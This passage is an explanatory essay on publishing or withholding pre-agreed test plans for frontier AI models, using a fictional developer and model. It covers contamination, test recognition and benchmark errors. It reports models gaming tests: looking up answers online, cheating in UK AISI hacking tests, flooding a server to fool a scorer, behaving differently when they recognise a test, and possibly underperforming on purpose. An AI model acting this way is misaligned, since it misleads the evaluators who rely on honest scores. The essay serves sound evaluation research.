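# Publishing or withholding evaluation plans agreed in advance for frontier AI models

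## What an evaluation plan contains and who might see it

An evaluation plan sets out in writing, before anyone tests an AI model, what the testers will look for, how they will test for it and which results will lead to which decisions. A plan counts as pre-agreed when the developer and a reviewer, such as a government testing institute, settle it before the developer finishes the model or before either side knows the test results. Such plans matter most for the strongest models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons. Outsiders need to know something about a test to judge it, but the test may stop working if everyone knows its details.

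Frontier models are, loosely, the strongest AI models, but stricter definitions vary. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), a voluntary agreement that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Lawmakers want a measurable threshold and have mostly based it on the amount of computation used in training. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The European Union's threshold for "systemic risk" is a tenth of that, 10^25, and *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses it as one of two markers of the frontier. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 instead calls for a classified benchmark of cyber capability to determine which models it covers,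 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Why settle the plan before the model exists

Someone who chooses the tests after seeing the results can pick those that support the conclusion they want. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a step-by-step protocol for planning AI tests, describes how a commercial developer might do this, by reporting only the benchmarks on which its model does well or by picking the most flattering metric. It draws a comparison with medicine, where drug companies hid evidence of side effects and most jurisdictions now require them to register a trial's methods and analysis beforehand, which researchers call preregistration.

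For dangerous abilities, developers are tempted to seek low scores instead, because a low score removes an obstacle to release. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, warn that evaluators could face incentives to choose tasks on which the model does badly. Choosing such tasks is much harder before the model exists, though a developer can still guess from its predecessor which tasks it will do badly on.

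An evaluation plan can be written before the model it will test is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this to limit p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until the wanted result turns up. It first ran 14 existing models through 11 configurations, and on 25 March 2026 it registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds. It then applied the same protocol to six models that companies released afterwards, counting only the first as the confirmatory test.

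Time is another reason to plan ahead, because evaluators often get a model shortly before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute therefore approves its experiments, and even draft reports of results, before it receives the model, as it explains in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A plan need not be rigid for any of this to work. Carro and colleagues accept departures so long as the final report explains them, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for documenting AI tests, asks evaluators to state beforehand which departures they will allow.

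### How the plan feeds a safety case

Test results are rarely conclusive on their own and usually serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the simplest version for AI, an inability argument, which holds that the model poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried.

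The running example here is a fictional company, Tarn, which is training a model called Heron and has agreed with a government institute how to find out whether Heron could help with cyberattacks. Tarn hopes to conclude that Heron adds no unacceptable cyber risk, but nobody can test that directly. Following the template of Goemans and colleagues, Tarn substitutes the narrower claim that Heron cannot raise a person without technical skills to the level of a junior security professional. That is still too broad to test, so Tarn narrows it to the claim that Heron will score below a fixed threshold on a suite of hacking exercises, which a test can settle. To use the result to support the original claim, Tarn must show that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the threshold separates trivial help from useful help, and that the testers brought out all of Heron's relevant abilities.

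The plan fixes those linking steps in advance, and they are the weakest part of the argument. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that a model's failure at an exercise is reassuring only if the model would need to be able to do the exercise to carry out the real attack. A low score means little if the model could cause the same harm in a way its testers didn't think of.

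Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with test flights only one step among many, whereas AI safety cases tend to start when the model is ready for release. A pre-agreed plan partly meets this objection, since Tarn has to think about danger early. But the plan governs only the testing, and Tarn can still train Heron on whatever it likes.

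### The parts of a plan

Heron's plan has eight parts.

| Part | Entry in the fictional plan |
|---|---|
| Purpose and threat scenario | Inform the decision on public release. The scenario: Heron helps someone without hacking skills to break into a water company's control systems. |
| Types of test | Automated hacking exercises, a trial with human novices, and attempts to defeat Heron's refusals. |
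| Elicitation | Testers use a version of Heron that does not refuse, give it a command line but no internet access, train it further on hacking problems and spend up to two weeks improving their prompts. |
| Test items | 160 exercises: 4 for first exploration, 116 for tuning, 40 for the final score. Only the institute has the last 40. |
| Scoring rules | Heron gets ten attempts at each exercise. One success is enough. |
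| Thresholds | At 10 solved out of 40, Tarn must strengthen its safeguards before release. At 16, Tarn must also delay release until a second review. |
| Timetable | Both sides sign in March. Training ends in September. Testing takes five weeks. |
| Who decides | The institute reports the scores. Tarn's safety board decides on release and explains any departure from the plan to the institute in writing. |

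The threat scenario specifies an attacker, a method and a target, the three elements that Goemans and colleagues use. They advise starting with the easiest scenarios because a model that can't help with a simple attack probably can't help with a hard one.

The plan for Heron includes two kinds of test because the first may show that the model has dangerous capabilities. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, including dangerous things, with testers helping it do its best. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections against misuse withstand attempts to defeat them. If Heron scores 12, the inability argument fails, and Tarn has to base its case for release on the safeguards.

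Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Too little elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. It is also the part of the plan that nobody can completely fix in advance, because nobody can know the best prompts for Heron until Heron exists. The AI Security Institute therefore preregisters its procedure for finding good prompts and settings and leaves the final ones open.

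A test item is a single question, task or simulated environment, together with its answer or scoring rule. Heron's items are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. The three-way division of the items follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported score, with no overlap. Testers who tune their prompts on the items used for the reported score will overstate what the model can do. The items, answer keys and scoring code together make up the test material. Much of the argument over disclosure depends on the distinction between this material and the description of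 the method.

Scoring rules, such as how many attempts a model gets, can decide the outcome. Suppose Heron has a 10% chance of solving an exercise on one attempt. With one attempt at each of the 40 exercises, it would solve about 4, well under the first threshold. With ten independent attempts at each, its chance of solving an exercise at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, so it would solve about 26, far over the second threshold. An outsider who is told only that Heron "stayed below the threshold" learns very little without also knowing how many attempts it had.

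A threshold is the result at which the plan requires a decision. To set one, the testers need to know how people perform on the exercises. In the example, novices with an internet search engine solve 4 of the 40 exercises and junior security professionals solve 16. Tarn and the institute put the first threshold at 10, well short of the professional level, because Goemans and colleagues recommend a cautious margin in case real attackers get more out of the model than the testers did. The same researchers doubt that anyone can yet convert test scores into reliable risk estimates, so the 10 is a joint judgement that outsiders might well want to dispute.

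The timetable limits how deep the testing can go. The AI Security Institute allows one to two weeks, including reporting, for its lightest tier of automated tests and several weeks for its most intensive tier, which can involve trials with human participants. Heron's five weeks would slightly exceed the 30 days that the US order gives the government for voluntary reviews.

Each decision can have a different decision-maker. The director of the National Security Agency designates the models that the US order covers, after consulting other officials, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). In Heron's plan, the institute measures and the company decides, so the public has an obvious reason to want to know what the company promised.

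### Hiding from the public and hiding from the developer

People who argue about secrecy in AI testing often fail to distinguish between keeping material from the public and keeping it from the developer. Publishing a plan reveals it to both, since the developer, Tarn, can read anything the public can. But if the government withholds a plan that Tarn helped to write, Tarn still knows what it helped write.

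Tarn has known the scenario, the kind of exercise, the scoring rules and the thresholds since March, six months before training ends. It also has more reason than anyone to train towards them. It could teach Heron to do badly on capture-the-flag exercises while leaving the underlying skill in place, or to refuse only the attacks on the safeguard list. Withholding the plan from the public wouldn't prevent either. The test items, here the 40 final exercises, are usually the only thing the institute can still hide from Tarn. They form a held-out test set, which testers keep from both the public and the developer so that nobody can train a model on it.

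Held-out sets guard against contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. According to the international network's guidance, models trained on a benchmark's contents, or even just its format, may score higher than they would on unseen material. Under a pre-agreed plan, Tarn knows the format, so a held-out set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

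An evaluation plan can still be known in advance while the test items stay hidden. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol for auditing AI research agents in which the tools, budgets, stopping rules and statistics are registered before the run, while the evaluator keeps the remaining reference data and the final scores sealed. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the US standards agency NIST has begun a similar programme for models that process images and text, using test data that the models cannot see in advance.

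If Heron runs on Tarn's own servers, every exercise passes through Tarn's computers during the test, so declining to send Tarn the items isn't enough to hide them. The AI Security Institute therefore cites non-logging guarantees, in which the developer promises to keep no record of the testers' queries, as a way to protect its tests. It also aims to share enough with companies for them to trust its results without revealing its full method. A reviewer can sometimes withhold parts of its method as well as the items. The institute in the example might agree the scenario and thresholds with Tarn but not reveal its best techniques for defeating safeguards.

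### Reasons and moments for disclosure

The two main reasons to withhold parts of a plan are to keep the test valid, as just explained, and to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. A realistic scenario for breaking into a water company is useful to someone who wants to do it, and the AI Security Institute notes that detailed work on such scenarios often draws on highly sensitive information about attackers and their methods. Companies also cite commercial secrecy, a reason the Seoul commitments recognise. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, doubts that this reason applies to everything in a plan, because companies already name their outside testers when they release a model, so naming them before training should do little commercial harm.

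The main reason to publish an evaluation plan is that outsiders can then judge it and hold developers to it. Belfield wants companies to state before training who will test the model, with what support and for how many weeks, so that others can later check whether they did as they said. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests for public scrutiny, except where this would alert malicious actors to new methods of attack. Current practice falls well short of either proposal. Carro and colleagues found that recent reports from the largest developers give very little information about why the developers chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others without reporting them.

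Most proposals end up somewhere between full publication and full secrecy. Selective disclosure means publishing some parts of a plan and withholding others for stated reasons. A trusted reviewer is an outside body that may see the withheld material in confidence and report publicly on what it found. A commitment, in the technical sense, is a published fingerprint of a private document, which later lets anyone with the document check that it has not changed. (The Seoul "commitments" are ordinary promises.)

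Disclosing a plan before testing lets critics object while it can still change. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), which set out the methods of a programme for testing the risks and impacts of AI, came close to this. Disclosing the plan with the results is too late for objections to improve the test, but readers can compare what the testers planned with what they did, provided they have some proof that the plan is the original one. Preregistration in the sciences often works this way, with researchers lodging a time-stamped plan that they may keep hidden until they publish.

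The last opportunity comes after the testers retire the test, perhaps because every strong model now solves nearly all of it. They can then release the items so that outsiders can look for wrong answers and badly built exercises. The first reason for secrecy no longer applies, since there is no test left to spoil, but the second may still apply. If one of Heron's exercises copies a real flaw in software that water companies use, releasing it is dangerous until every company has repaired or replaced that software.

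## What goes wrong when test details are public

Published test details can reach a model through its training data or, if it has internet access, during the test. Either way, the score can change even though the model is no more or less dangerous. The size of the error depends on what leaked and how the model used it. Depending on what the test was for, a leak can make a harmless model look dangerous or hide a real danger.

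### Copies in the training data

Developers train models on much of the public internet, so a published test item can end up in the training data by accident. If the answer is there too, the model can reproduce it instead of working it out.

Researchers can sometimes show that a model has memorised a public test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet trained to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the input. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the reference answer all matched the original, apart from spacing and capital letters. By that standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced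 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a typo in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Both figures are probably too low, since a model may remember an answer without reciting it word for word.

Scoring code can leak as well. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer, and hidden automatic tests check the result. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but does not specify vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. They also let it work through 63 tasks normally, and an automatic judge found that it stated hidden rules on 9 of them, compared with 1 for its predecessor.

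OpenAI has dropped a major benchmark partly for this reason. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, and developers widely used it to report how well their models write software. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original bug fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores.

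The same audit also found errors that lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its earlier models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests or descriptions that made them very hard or impossible to solve. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model without inside knowledge could hardly score much above 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. OpenAI became suspicious partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken too.

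### How much a leak changes the score

A simple formula gives the size of the error:

observed score = (1 − c) × p + c × m

Here c is the share of compromised items, p is the model's true success rate and m is its success rate on the compromised items. Suppose c is 30%, p is 50% and m is 95%. The observed score is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 95% = 63.5%, which is 13.5 points above the true rate.

The error equals c × (m − p), so a leak raises the score most when the model would otherwise have failed. If the model could already solve 90% of the items, the same leak would add only 1.5 points.

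A large leak can produce only a small error in a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. But this correction is harsh because it assumes the model could not have solved any of the leaked items unaided. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 80% of the items had leaked and the corrected score fell from 91% to 17%. These figures imply that ERNIE solved about 92% of the leaked items, which it had recited, and about 86% of the rest. If the rest were equally hard and new to ERNIE, the leak added only about 5 points. If ERNIE had memorised many of those too, its true ability could be much lower.

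Researchers can write new problems to check whether exposure to public ones has inflated a model's scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty. According to the summary in *CleanScore* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 8% for some model families and hardly at all for others. *CleanScore* followed up that experiment with a more careful design. Its researchers registered their plan, tested models on newly written versions of benchmark items, and used a private bank of questions for comparison. They also deliberately leaked the original wording to models to measure how much of the benefit carried over to unseen paraphrases.

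Some public tests show no sign of inflated scores. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, has a public part and a private part. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public part. The benchmark was new, though, so the models may have had little chance to train on it.

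*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that contamination raises the scores of widely used public models but rarely changes their order. That is reassuring for someone choosing between models, but an evaluation plan usually depends on absolute scores. Tarn must strengthen Heron's safeguards if Heron solves 10 of the 40 final exercises, however well other companies' models do. The paper's method also cannot detect contamination that affects all models equally, which could push every model over a fixed threshold.

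### Reworded items and practice on similar tasks

Searching the training data for test items and deleting them works for exact copies, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes that text-matching filters miss paraphrases, and that a dataset derived from a benchmark can contaminate a model even if it contains no item word for word.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common such paraphrases are. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for examples that look different from a test item but teach the model how to solve it. They covered all the data from the later stages of training but only 1% from the first and largest stage. Even so, they found at least one such example for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the website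 Codeforces. They then ran the filters that several developers have described. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the examples that matched the Codeforces problems. Together, the filters removed 11% of those and less than 1% of the examples that matched MBPP.

The same researchers tested how these examples affect scores by training Olmo 3 on reworked versions of half the items in MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the other half, which the model had never seen in any form. Accuracy on a similar test with detective stories stayed flat. This suggests that the model had learned the benchmark rather than reasoning in general, but the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective test throughout.

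In a more realistic experiment with a smaller dose, the researchers generated 500 synthetic variants of MuSR items and mixed them into a training set of 10,000 examples, with four variants for each original item. This matched the rate at which they estimated such examples occur in Olmo 3's real training data. After training on this mix, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on items whose variants were not in the training set than the same models did after training without any variants.

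The effect of training on reworked test problems varied between benchmarks. Reworked logic puzzles barely raised accuracy on the ZebraLogic benchmark, and one way of reworking them lowered it by more than 8 points. Training on reworked MBPP problems raised accuracy on unseen MBPP problems by 7 points, but it also raised accuracy on HumanEval, so the model had probably learned some real programming.

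The formula misses this kind of error. None of the unseen MuSR items had leaked, so c was zero for them, yet accuracy on them rose by about 20 points. The formula would also miss the effect of a developer using a released item as a pattern. Developers now often use AI to generate training examples, and Spiesberger and colleagues note that some of these systems deliberately reword existing data at scale. If the institute published one of Heron's exercises as an illustration, Tarn could ask another model for ten thousand similar ones. Heron would then be well prepared for the test even though Tarn's training data contained no test items.

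Rewriting the test is not a dependable fix either. *CleanScore* describes a 2025 comparison of twenty ways to update a benchmark, in which no method that kept the questions' meaning made the test reliably more resistant to contamination than the original.

A developer can prepare a model for a test without seeing its questions, by training it on similar tasks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers gave all the models the same extra training on relevant tasks, such as questions from other multiple-choice tests to prepare for MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

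Format alone explained much of the difference. On two other benchmarks, which didn't use multiple choice, the newer models had no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Those models are now old, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found signs of something similar in 2026. It used MaxxBench, which makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points may be partly due to the changes making some tasks harder.

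### Looking up answers during the test

A model with internet access can find a test answer online that was never in its training data. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination. It can spoil even a test released after the model.

In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search the logs of its own earlier tests for cases in which a model had looked up the answer, and staff checked every success the tool flagged. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises from past competitions. Competitors have published walkthroughs of many of these exercises online. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved an exercise by finding the answer online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. It also checked 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On two of them, o3 had looked at a newer version of the software that already contained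 the bug fix. The tool may have missed some cases, but if the true rates are close to these, the effect on the scores would be small.

The effect was much larger in a later experiment at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of its successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. Cursor then deleted the record of later changes from each project and blocked nearly all internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

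If Opus 4.8 Max had been unable to solve any of the tasks that it looked up, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73%, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks unaided. Counting lookups therefore overstates how much they inflated the score, and a second run with the answers out of reach gives a better estimate. That estimate still depends on the set-up. Jain notes that models tried such shortcuts more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

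In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on cheating in its own hacking tests, in which it ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts and all kinds of cheating, such as attacks on computers outside the test, so online searches for solutions account for only part of them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists such searches among the common methods, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol relied on them most. AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some attempts. Staff also read the transcripts before AISI publishes any capability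 results, and as far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has affected its published figures.

Cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up answers but changes what the test measures. AISI deliberately leaves it on in cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it. Heron's plan allows a command line but no internet, so Heron's score may understate what a real attacker could do with its help.

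Secrecy wouldn't prevent every shortcut. CAISI has a partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model must attack a server through a particular known flaw. Several models instead found cruder ways to cause the effect the scoring system checked for. One of them, GPT-4o, flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. A weakness in the scoring allowed this, whether or not the task was public.

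### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is taking a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

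Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Noticing a test may not change what a model does, but there is some evidence that it can. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment with tests for scheming, which give a model the chance to break rules in secret. Models secretly broke rules less often when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and interventions that removed this reasoning could make them do so more often.

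Recognising a test can distort a model's results in either direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a capability evaluation, it might deliberately do worse than it can. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and argues that recognising tests is not a single ability, so a model that shows no sign of it in one experiment may show it in another.

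None of this shows how much publication contributes, because a model can often guess from the task alone that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can recognise a test. Some tasks look like tests because they are unusual and the stakes are high. If the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test is still a fair guide to behaviour. It is a less reliable guide when the surroundings reveal the test, for instance through tools or file names that occur nowhere else. Publication probably adds most to this second kind of recognition. If Heron's training data included the plan for its own test, Heron might know that a break-in at a water company with a secret string to find is an exercise.

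### Whether a leak makes a model look safer

Suppose the institute had published 12 of Heron's 40 final exercises as samples and then used them in the test anyway. In the formula, c is then 30%. The table gives Heron's expected score in four cases, along with the thresholds from its plan, which calls for stronger safeguards at 10 exercises and a delay as well at 16.

| What happened | True success rate (p) | Success rate on the 12 published exercises (m) | Expected score out of 40 | What the plan requires |
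|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron is a weak hacker and never saw the exercises | 20% | 20% | 8 | Nothing |
| Heron is a weak hacker but learned the answers | 20% | 95% | 17 | Stronger safeguards and a delay |
| Heron is a good hacker and never saw the exercises | 50% | 50% | 20 | Stronger safeguards and a delay |
| Heron is a good hacker but learned to refuse or fail the published exercises | 50% | 5% | About 15 | Stronger safeguards only |

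Learning the test answers makes Heron look more dangerous than it is. This mistake is safer for the public than the opposite one, but it still does harm. Tarn would delay a model for no good reason, and once people expect leaks to inflate scores, a company can dismiss a real warning as contamination.

In the last row, the leak hides a real danger. Tarn might cause this on purpose, but ordinary safety training could also cause it. Companies teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a published list of such requests is convenient training material. Heron's testers avoid refusals by using a version that does not refuse, but this might not help if Heron had learned to attempt the exercises and get them wrong.

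A safeguard evaluation might measure the share of attacks that get through, so a lower score is better. Suppose 30% of all attacks initially get past Heron's protections. The institute publishes 60% of the attacks on its list, and Tarn trains Heron until only 1% of those still work. The score is then 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 1%, or 12.6%. Part of this improvement is real and useful, because many attackers will copy what they find online. But people who invent their own attacks will still succeed 30% of the time, so the score makes the safeguards look more than twice as strong against them as they are.

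### Publishing the method and hiding the items

Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that testers can avoid most of these problems by publishing how a test works and keeping its contents private. Their model is the SAT, an American college admission test whose makers publish detailed specifications and studies of how well it predicts students' grades, but keep the current questions secret.

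Hiding test items prevents exact copies and online lookups if the items are original. The items in Cybench and SWE-bench Verified came from public competitions and public software, so keeping the selection secret would have protected them only slightly. Items can also leak during the test if the model runs on its developer's servers, which is why Truong and colleagues want AI tests guarded more strictly than human exams.

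Scores can leak information too. *BAITBENCH* lists repeated testing on the same hidden items as a separate form of contamination. If Tarn could submit successive versions of Heron and get a score for each, it could release whichever happened to score lowest, without ever seeing an exercise.

Hiding the items does much less to prevent practice. In the MuSR experiment, after the model trained on variants of half the items, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on the unseen half, which was in effect a hidden test set. An institute that releases some exercises as samples and hides the rest takes the same risk. Releasing only a description is safer, but the comparison of 56 models suggests that knowing the format and subject can be enough to raise a score.

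Such practice may matter less than it seems in tests for dangerous capabilities. To correct for it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same training on the task before the test. Heron's plan already includes something similar, because the testers train Heron further on hacking problems to bring out its full ability. If Tarn has already done some of that training, the testers have less to add. Tarn would distort the result more by training Heron to do badly on this type of exercise, since the testers could not be sure that their own training had reversed the effect.

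Tarn helped to write the plan, so publishing the method also tells it nothing new. The case for publishing is therefore stronger for a pre-agreed plan than for an ordinary benchmark, which the developers being tested might otherwise know nothing about. But publication does help other developers whose models may face the same test, and the description of the test will end up in later models' training data.

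The case for publishing is weakest for attacks on safeguards, because it is hard to separate the method from the test items. The institute can say that Heron must find a secret string in a simulated computer system without revealing anything about that system. But if it says that its testers get past refusals by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts, it reveals the attack itself. Tarn can then train Heron against that technique before the test, and anyone else can try it on models that haven't been trained to resist it.

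## What goes wrong when plans are kept from outsiders

Keeping a test secret protects it from leaks but prevents outsiders from checking it. Publishing the plan lets them find mistakes in the tests, notice if someone changes a threshold or method after seeing the results, and compare models that different bodies have tested. It also gives every developer the same notice of what testers expect. Outsiders usually need the test items to find mistakes. A description of the method is mostly enough for the other purposes, and it is safer to release.

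### Finding mistakes in the tests

Public benchmarks contain many errors. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most tasks have a numerical answer, and 42.2% in safety and alignment, the highest of any field. Tasks with complicated environments and grading rules, such as those in a test like Heron's, leave more room for unstated assumptions. Some of the flagged tasks may be fine, since an AI made the judgements.

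AI auditors report far more problems than human experts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tried five models as auditors on 50 tasks from BIXBench, which tests data analysis in biology. Independent experts had already revised 17 of those tasks, fixing 24 separate problems by the researchers' count. Each AI auditor reported between 43 and 114 problems. The extra reports could be false alarms or real errors that the experts missed. The most common complaint was that the instructions left out a choice made in the reference solution, so other valid approaches lost marks.

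Outsiders can also look for bad questions statistically if they know how each model did on each question. For example, a question that weak models get right and strong models get wrong may have the wrong answer in the key. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used such patterns to choose questions for experts to review in nine benchmarks. At best, 84% of the flagged questions had a real problem. Outsiders can't use this method if an institute publishes only total scores. The institute could instead publish a table of which models solved which numbered exercises, without revealing the exercises. Outsiders could then point to suspicious ones, though only someone with access to the exercises could confirm an error.

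A thorough check takes a lot of work. When OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken. In one case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test expected two. Other tasks had tests so lax that incomplete solutions passed, so errors like these can make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is.

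All but 12 of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, are private. At its launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). The next month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the test (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Outsiders had little chance of finding these errors because they could see so few of the problems. But Epoch AI found them without publishing the rest, so publication is not the only remedy.

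Audits need checking too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes code that was meant to test whether reformatting multiple-choice questions changed models' scores, but left every question unchanged. The researchers published a log of such bugs and their fixes so that readers could check their work.

### Noticing a change after the results

Small changes to a scoring rule can reverse a decision. Suppose Heron has a 4% chance of solving an exercise on each attempt. If the testers counted all ten attempts, as planned, Heron would solve about 13 of the 40 exercises, and Tarn would have to strengthen its safeguards. If they counted only the first five, Heron would solve about 7, and Tarn would not have to do anything. Tarn could then announce that Heron had stayed below the threshold, and only someone who knew the original rule would notice the change.

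*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, a practice they call "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

Registration also discourages researchers from leaving out inconvenient models. The plan in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* covered mid-tier conversational models that four named companies released after the registration date, and listed the exclusions. Readers can check the companies' releases against that rule to see whether the researchers skipped an eligible model.

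The institute can also act as a check on a pre-agreed plan, because it has its own copy and can object if Tarn changes the rules. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, accepts either a public statement or one shared with a credible third party as protection against changing the criteria later. Private registration is enough if that third party will speak up, but it may not be when both sides would like the change. Tarn wants to release Heron, and an institute that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation might not want a quarrel.

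*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) favours a public record of the harms, sampling strategy and decision criteria, with independent bodies holding the test items under controlled access. This would let the public notice if a threshold changed without spoiling the test.

### Comparing results from different testers

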